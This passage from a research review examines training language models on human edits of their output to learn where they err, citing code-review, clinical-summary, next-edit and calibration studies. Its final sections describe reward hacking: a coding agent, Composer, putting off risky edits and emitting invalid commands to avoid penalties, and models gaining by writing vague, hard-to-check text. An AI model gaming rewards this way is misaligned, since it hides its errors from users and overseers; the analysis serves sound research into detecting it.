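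Small revisions aren't necessarily corrections, though they look like the better label for training a model on its mistakes. Gurov took the 1% of new lines in each project that the predictive model rated most likely to need a small revision, leaving out obvious cases such as forgotten debugging output. Within a year, 49% of these lines had changed, against 21% of lines overall. Gurov read 40 of them. Of the 22 that had changed, most had small follow-up edits, such as a label renamed together with the key it belonged to. The strongest predictor was how a line had entered the project, especially whether its commit added only a few lines to the file. Habits that programmers consider bad practice added almost nothing to the model's predictions, and some were associated with fewer revisions.

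Measured accuracy also depends on how the data is split. When Gurov split lines into training and test sets by file, the model predicted removals with an overall concordance of 0.83. When the model trained on older lines and was tested on newer ones, concordance was 0.72. Lines from one commit tend to be kept or removed together, and a split by file can put some of them in the training set and the rest in the test set. The same leak could make a predictor of edits look better than it is.

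Comparisons of how soon people change code by different authors can also depend on the method of analysis. In their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis to see which choices affected the result. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions across projects indicated that people changed code by Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, sooner than code by people. Only 3 of the 22 did when the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Ignoring changes to names, values and formatting altered the size of the differences but never their direction.

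### Remarks in code review

Code reviewers look for problems while the code is still new. Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018), in *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction*, tried to predict which parts of a change a reviewer could safely skip. They used more than five years of records from a German software company with about 18 developers. People wrote the code, but anyone who checks a model's output also has to decide which parts they can safely skip.

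The records did not link reviewers' remarks to the code that had led to them, so the researchers treated changes made after a review as remarks and traced them back to the code that had probably prompted them. In a check of 100 remarks from an early version of the data, 19 were not real remarks, and only 71 were traced correctly. The researchers removed some of this noise, then used a program that proposed rules for skipping code, with feedback from developers at the company.

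On 311 new tasks, the final rules would have let reviewers skip 25.2% of the parts of a typical change and 23.2% of the changed lines of Java, the company's main programming language. Skipping them would have lost 12 of 1,940 remarks, but six of those turned out not to be real losses. The most serious of the other six were three mistakes in documentation for customers. With a standard rule-learning method, reviewers would have skipped about twice as many parts per change but lost about a quarter of the remarks.

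On the training data, 84% of the savings came from three simple rules that required little judgment about the code: skip changes that affect only spacing, changes that affect only the list of imported packages, and files that are not text. Baum and colleagues had shown that one can identify code that hardly ever draws a remark, which is easier than finding code that will. Some developers objected to skipping anything, however small the measured risk. The company decided to show reviewers the predictions without hiding any code.

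A review comment does not always lead to an edit. Rahman, Roy and Kula (2018) examined 1,116 review comments on four commercial systems in *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*. For 44% of the comments, no later commit changed code within ten lines of the comment. They cite an earlier study of five Microsoft projects that rated 34.5% of comments as not useful. Their model predicted whether a comment would lead to a nearby change with 66% accuracy, compared with 56% for always predicting a change.

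Some of the review comments classed as "non-useful" because no nearby change followed may have pointed to real problems. The programmer might have disagreed, put the fix off or made it in another part of the code. Other comments were only questions, such as "Only check postable services?", which the programmer could answer without changing anything. An edit record leaves out the comments and the reasons no change followed, so unchanged code that a reviewer doubted looks the same as unchanged code that a reviewer approved.

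More recent work mostly has models write the review. *Automating Code Review* (Tufano and Bavota, 2025) counts 119 papers that automate some part of reviewing. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of the datasets from the era of language models concern the review itself, mainly writing comments. The number of datasets that treat analysing a change as a separate task has fallen from 14 to one.

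Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested such systems on changes that had caused costly failures at a company whose online service has nearly 400 million daily users. Four earlier programs for writing review comments found at most 2% of the faults. Lu and colleagues' system, which used several copies of a language model to write, merge and filter comments, found up to 42%, but at that setting 91% of its comments were false alarms. With the largest model and stricter filtering, it found 20% of the faults with 75% false alarms. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 45 cases. The language models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

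These faults had already got past whatever review the company gave them, so a record of reviewers' edits would have labelled the faulty code as sound. The earlier programs were trained on code review data, which may be one reason they missed nearly everything, though they also used older and mostly much smaller models.

### Delay and extra information

A clinician edits the draft before signing it, so the record is complete soon after the model writes the note. The record for merged code takes much longer to complete. In Rahman and colleagues' first study, half of the changed lines took more than about 40 days to change. Of the human-written lines, 9.6% changed within two weeks and 34.5% by the end of the study, so a record that stopped after two weeks would have labelled most of the lines that eventually changed as "kept".

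Waiting longer captures more errors, but also more changes unrelated to errors, because the project keeps developing. Very early edits can also be unrelated to errors. Gurov found that 11.5% of small revisions came within a day of the line's creation, and regards these as part of the original work. Review remarks avoid much of this difficulty because they come before the project has changed much.

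The people who edit also know different things. A clinician was in the room with the patient and may see test results that arrive later. A programmer who changes code months after the merge may have error reports from users, or a requirement that did not exist when the agent wrote the code. A reviewer mostly judges the code as submitted, using general knowledge of the project, so an edit that follows a review comment is more likely to concern something that was wrong when the code was written.

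Developers have some control over whether an edit is grounded. If the software for medical notes gave the model the blood test as well as the conversation, leaving out the high potassium would be a real omission, and the clinician's edit would be grounded. But developers can't give an agent information about what its users will want next year.

### What unedited text shows

A passage may stay unedited because someone checked it and found it correct, because someone read it and missed the error, or because nobody read it. Edit records usually look the same in all three cases.

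The share of passages people read can greatly affect how likely an unedited passage is to be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages are wrong, and that a person who reads a wrong passage corrects it 80% of the time and leaves correct passages alone. If people read everything, they correct 80 passages, and 20 of the 920 unedited passages (2.2%) are wrong. If they read only a random quarter, they correct about 20, and about 80 of the 980 unedited passages (8.2%) are wrong, which is only slightly below the original 10%.

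A developer who also knew which passages people had read could divide the unedited ones into two groups. Of the 230 that someone had read, 5 would be wrong, again 2.2%. Of the 750 that nobody had read, 75 would be wrong, or 10%. Editing software could record which passages appeared on the screen and for how long, although people may not read every passage that appears.

Clinicians are supposed to review the whole note before they sign it, so an unedited sentence in a note should mean more than an unedited line in a large project. How much more depends on how carefully they read, which a record of edits cannot show. Merged code may have no reader at all. Rahman and colleagues point out that code may survive because it works, because nobody has found its defects yet, or because it is in a part of the system that people rarely change.

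This also suggests another reason why a file's recent history predicts changes so well. Programmers working in a file have more opportunities to notice its errors and more reasons to change it. A predictor that relies on the file's history may therefore be predicting where people will work, and it will give low edit likelihoods to errors in files that nobody opens.

Reviewers' attention varies in the same way. One of Baum and colleagues' rules was to skip any commit that changed 274 files or more, because reviewers had made few remarks on such commits. Many very large commits are routine changes, such as renaming something everywhere, but the researchers acknowledge that reviewers may also be less likely to find the problems in a commit of that size.

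## Experiments that train models on edits

Models can be trained on edits to write the revised text, to predict where people will make changes, or to report doubts about what they have written. Only the last is self-knowledge in the sense used here. Most experiments have trained models to write the revised text, which can improve a draft without teaching the model to identify which parts are wrong.

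### Three ways to learn from a revision

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) derive three training methods from one log, in which each entry has a request x, the model's response y and the user's edited version y′.

Supervised fine-tuning treats the edited version as the right answer and trains the model π to raise its log-probability, log π(y′ | x). It ignores the original response. If users fix only part of what bothers them, the model learns to imitate incomplete corrections.

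Preference learning uses both versions. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, makes the edited version more probable relative to the original by maximising

log σ(β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]).

Here π₀ is a copy of the model from before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the model stays to that copy. The original and edited texts are identical up to the first edit, so the terms for the text before it cancel out. DPO therefore uses the location of the first edit only to change what the model writes from there on.

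The third method trains a second model to predict how much people will edit a response. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, then favours responses with less predicted editing. Misra and colleagues analysed this method mathematically but did not run it, because it was hard to implement. Their version scores each response by the largest amount of editing that any model consistent with the log would predict. This guards against favouring a response only because the second model underestimates how much people will edit it.

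In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and another language model, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user. This user had preferences that the request did not mention, such as a professional greeting or a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user edited each text to satisfy all of the preferences, while a "weak" user edited for only a few of them each time. The trained models then wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table gives the average number of edits per response token.

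| | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Supervised and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The last method keeps all the trained models and learns during use which one's outputs need the least editing. Supervised training on summaries worked much better with a strong user than with a weak one, as the theory predicts. Combining supervised training with DPO cut the editing of summaries by more than half for both users.

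These results show that a model can learn people's tastes from their edits, but not that it can learn about its errors, because the simulated users edited to suit preferences that the model could not infer from the request. In the earlier formula, such edits count towards f, the rate of changes to sound text. Misra and colleagues also did not test whether the trained models could predict which passages the user would change.

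Real edits can be mostly about taste too. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 model-written paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, removing clichés and unnecessary explanations, for example. The researchers argue that models do not inherently know which parts of their writing need improvement. Given examples of the writers' edits in the prompt, models could find and rewrite weak passages. Expert judges preferred the results to the original drafts, but liked the writers' own revisions best.

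*Confident but Wrong* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can learn to revise text without learning where to revise it. It tests Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on correcting machine translations. The model copied 93.5% of the tokens unchanged, and it gave an average probability of 0.95 both to the tokens it was right to copy and to those it should have changed. It was about as confident in its unnecessary changes (0.80) as in its correct ones (0.81). A larger model might do better, and some of the "missed" changes may only be differences from one editor's wording.

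### Fine-tuning on clinical edits

Jeong and colleagues tested training on edits that concern facts. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to write a summary of a patient's stay from the earlier notes, using data from 5,821 hospital admissions. The target was each model's own draft after the simulated revisions described in the previous section. Many revisions contained facts from the clinician's summary that were not in the earlier notes.

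The researchers measured coverage with MEDCON, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the medical terms in a generated summary match those in the clinician's. They measured support with several scores, including a 1-to-5 rating of how accurate the summary is given the notes.

| | Coverage before | Coverage after raw edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after raw edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
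| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

After training on the raw edits, the models included more of what a clinician would have included, but also more statements that the notes did not support. Two other measures of support fell significantly for all three models.

Jeong and colleagues then used their taxonomy to filter the training data. One filter undid clinical edits that the notes could not explain, and a stricter one also undid edits that seemed to reflect a clinician's personal style. With either filter, Gemma's coverage improved significantly and its support was about as good as before training, or better. Qwen and Llama generally improved in coverage with little or no loss of support. Removing more ungrounded edits made the summaries better supported but hardly changed the gains in coverage.

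For Qwen and Llama, the stricter filter gave the best support but smaller gains in coverage. It may have removed some useful edits, because the program that sorted them recognised personal style only slightly better than chance.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained with the first filter did at least as well as the untrained model in nine admissions, and the model trained with the stricter filter did so in six. Ten admissions are too few to rank the two filters, but the nurse practitioners' judgments of raw-edit training agree with the automatic scores. The public hospital data may lack notes the clinicians had, so some edits probably looked ungrounded when they were not.

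The experiment did not ask the models to mark doubtful statements. If it had, ungrounded edits might have taught them to mark correctly copied test results as doubtful, which would be less harmful than inventing newer results.

### Predicting a programmer's next edit

Several code editors already use models that predict where people will edit. If a programmer renames a function, for example, the editor suggests moving to a line that still uses the old name.

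*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that serves over 20,000 developers at the Chinese company Ant Group. One model predicts the location of the next edit from the current code and the programmer's last few edits, and another writes the edit. The training data came from recorded editing sessions. When a language model judged that an edit did not follow from the earlier ones, the researchers relabeled the example so that the correct answer was to stay at the current location.

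They first trained the location model on about 60,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct location and −1 for any other answer. The table shows accuracy for three base models.

| | Should move, before reinforcement learning | Should move, after | Should stay, before | Should stay, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.6% | 75.6% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
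| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.8% | 65.6% | 94.0% | 86.5% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 72.6% | 77.7% | 94.1% | 85.0% |

The further training made all three models propose moves more often. Chen and colleagues call the loss on the "stay" cases minor and accept it because moves are more common in practice. But the loss was larger than the gain on the "move" cases, and the test had as many "move" cases as "stay" cases, so overall accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

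The reward does not train the model to express uncertainty. If a location has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for proposing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The model maximizes its expected reward by naming the most likely location, whether p is 0.9 or 0.4, and a user cannot tell these cases apart.

Reinforcement learning can also make such a model suggest edits less readily. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a model in Microsoft's editor VS Code that predicts where the programmer will edit next. The first version suggested moves too often because its training data had few examples of staying put, and adding more of these helped. Reinforcement learning then rewarded predictions close to where the programmer's cursor went and penalised unnecessary moves. After this training, programmers rejected fewer suggestions.

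The kind of edit record also matters. GitHub, which developed the feature with Microsoft, first trained a next-edit model on pull requests. The model tended to avoid editing unfinished code and often did nothing. Pull requests contain the finished change but not the order of the edits or the programmer's abandoned attempts, so GitHub instead recorded volunteers as they worked.

General-purpose models can also predict next edits. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 210 sequences of edits taken from commits. Claude 4 Opus chose the right place for the next edit in 80% of them, and a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B trained for the task did so in 76%. But the test used only edits that added code, so it has no cases where someone had to remove faulty code.

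All these systems predict a programmer's next step, which is different from finding faults in a model's output. Renaming a function breaks the lines that call it, though they were correct before. The programmer's last edit is the main clue to where the next one will fall, but a draft that a model has just written has no earlier edits.

### Learning when to make no suggestion

Developers have also trained models on people's reactions to the models' own suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company Cursor does this for a model that suggests code as programmers type. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

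0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code. The method requires reactions to the current version of the model, so the company releases a new version and collects new data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer unwanted ones. GitHub reports similar changes for its next-edit model, whose November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the previous version and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate.

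This is closer to self-knowledge, because the model's behaviour depends on how people are likely to judge its own output. Jackson and colleagues assume that the model internally represents whether p, the chance of acceptance, exceeds 25%, but do not measure this. The user sees no probability, so a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance looks the same as one with a 95% chance. Acceptance also differs from correctness, since programmers reject correct code they don't need and accept code with bugs they haven't noticed.

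### Training a model to state its confidence

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on where people edited its output and then tested whether its stated doubts were calibrated. The closest experiments use correctness labels instead of edits.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, answer it and state the probability q that its answer is correct. Let o be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward is

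o − (q − o)²,

which is 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier score of the stated probability. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when it states q = p, and is then p². Since p² increases with p, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Some combinations of correctness reward and calibration score let a model earn more by being wrong on purpose. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 would earn 0. With the Brier score, the uncertain answer earns 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. It is less clear how often models exploit such flaws. *On the effectiveness of reward functions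 in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried rewards open to this kind of exploitation but showed no concrete evidence that it happened in practice.

The main training task was to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to answer with confidence. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions.

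| | Correctness reward only | Correctness reward, separate classifier | Correctness and Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training task** | | | |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| **Other questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
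| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Training with the Brier reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's stated confidence still only moderately distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score on the training task was 0.21, and always stating 62% would have scored 0.235, so its skill score was only about 0.1.

The separate classifier was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge answers from the model that had only the correctness reward. It did nearly as well as self-reports on the training task but much worse on the other questions. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers may do better because it can draw on the internal representations it used to produce them. They also suggest that reasoning about uncertainty may help, or that confidence may generalise better because it had to keep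 up with the model's changing ability during training. The classifier and the self-reporting model judged different answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of privileged access.

These probabilities cover whole answers, whereas the proposal needs one for each passage. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. Another model with access to evidence rated how factual each sentence was, and the reward was a logarithmic score of how well the confidence matched the rating. Zhang and colleagues report better calibration than earlier methods on three sets of questions. Their method was also about 20 times faster than methods that compare many samples.

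Zhang and colleagues trained their other version with DPO. Each training pair contained the same sentences twice, once with the fact-checker's ratings as confidence scores and once with random wrong scores. A developer could try the proposal by replacing the fact-checker's ratings with the share of people who edited each sentence.

More recent work has refined these methods but still uses correctness labels. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to give a probability for each claim in a long answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' reward and also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

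### Models that overwrite their own words

Some models can revise a text while writing it. A diffusion language model starts with a block of hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, many at a time. Tokens filled in during the same round may not fit together, so newer versions can overwrite tokens they have already written. To do this well, they have to recognise which tokens are wrong.

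*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that standard training scores only the model's guesses for hidden tokens, so the model's confidence in a visible token need not reflect whether that token is correct. The paper's remedy is to replace about 10% of the visible tokens with random wrong ones and train the model to give those a low probability.

*Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) trained an open diffusion model, LLaDA2.1-mini, to correct its own mistakes. The model filled in hidden tokens in 50,000 educational texts, then was trained to replace its wrong guesses and keep its correct ones. Yao used the model's own mistakes because they usually fit the sentence, which makes them harder to spot than random replacements such as "banana" for "capital".

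| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per 100 tokens before | Edits per 100 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics | 82.3% | 87.8% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Physical common sense | 82.4% | 84.0% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Trivia | 43.7% | 44.6% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.0% | 30.0% | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The model made fewer changes on every test, and its accuracy rose or stayed the same. The untrained model sometimes reasoned correctly in mathematics but then gave the wrong final number. On trivia questions, it often revised long answers too much.

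*Beyond Replacement* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) added insertions and deletions. Wang and colleagues aligned the model's draft with the correct text to derive a label for each token, much as researchers derive labels from human edits. If a word is missing, the token to the right of the gap gets the label, following the rule WMT adopted in 2022. This training raised the average score on twelve tests from 54.9 to 57.1, though five scores fell. When the model had to fill in a whole block at once and then repair it, the average rose from 27.5 to 47.2.

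In both experiments, the "correct text" is an existing text that the model did not write, so a good synonym counts as an error. A person's revision of the model's own draft would be a better target, because editors usually keep wording that is good enough. Wang and colleagues' alignment could use such revisions directly. But both experiments mainly measure the quality of the finished text. Improvements in quality do not show that the model's confidence in the remaining tokens is calibrated, and the reader gets no warning about tokens that are still wrong.

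### An objective for training on edits

The proposal could adapt its training objective from the methods for stated confidence. The model would write each passage and then state the probability that a person will edit it. Training would minimise the Brier score of these probabilities, with an outcome of 1 for an edited passage and 0 for an unedited one. For text that no editor has worked on, a predictor's estimate would replace the outcome. If the software shows the stated probabilities to users, the edits should come from a control group that does not see them, for the reasons given earlier.

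If training changes only the stated probabilities and not the passages, the model does best by stating e, the actual likelihood of an edit. If training can also change the passages, the model can improve its score by writing passages that people almost never or almost always edit, because even a perfect forecast has an expected penalty of e(1 − e), which is lowest when e is near 0 or 1.

A developer might add a reward of 1 for each unedited passage to discourage the model from writing passages that people always edit. The combined reward has the same form as Damani and colleagues' reward, with "unedited" in place of "correct". The average reward for a passage is then at most (1 − e)². The table applies this to the invented adjective and operator from the formal analysis.

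| | Adjective | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability, p | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Edit likelihood, e | 0.195 | 0.11 |
| Highest average reward for correct text, (1 − p)² | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Highest average reward for unedited text, (1 − e)² | 0.65 | 0.79 |

With correctness labels, the model receives more than twice as much reward for text like the adjective as for text like the operator, but with edit labels it receives more for text like the operator. The shortcut is to write what editors will leave alone, which a model could do by making fewer mistakes, but also by making claims that are hard to check, writing vaguely or leaving out anything risky.

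Training on a predictor's estimates changes the model's incentive, because the model can reach zero penalty on any passage by stating the same probability as the predictor. It therefore has no direct reason to change the passage. If the developer also rewards passages that the predictor rates as unlikely to be edited, the model can gain by writing passages whose faults the predictor does not recognise.

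### The shortcut in a real product

Something similar happened with Composer, Cursor's coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions and releases new versions as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the company had not noticed and adjusted the reward.

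Composer also learned to produce invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company had been discarding examples with invalid commands from the training data. Both examples suggest that the model had some information about where it would probably fail, and that training taught it to avoid the penalty instead of reporting the risk. Neither shows a model learning to write errors that people overlook, which would be harder to detect because users wouldn't complain about errors they hadn't noticed.

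Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice. In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Either better code or less visible faults could explain both changes.

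A developer can remove much of the incentive by training the stated probabilities separately from the text. For example, the developer can leave the writing model unchanged and train a copy to add the probabilities afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' pairs have a similar effect, because both versions contain the same sentences and differ only in the scores. The developer could still train the model to write better text, using tests or expert judgements of correctness.

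If edits do influence the writing, the developer can check for the shortcut by regularly repeating the expert audit described earlier. When people edit less, the model has probably improved if the experts also find fewer errors. If the experts find as many errors as before, the model has learned to write mistakes that people leave alone.
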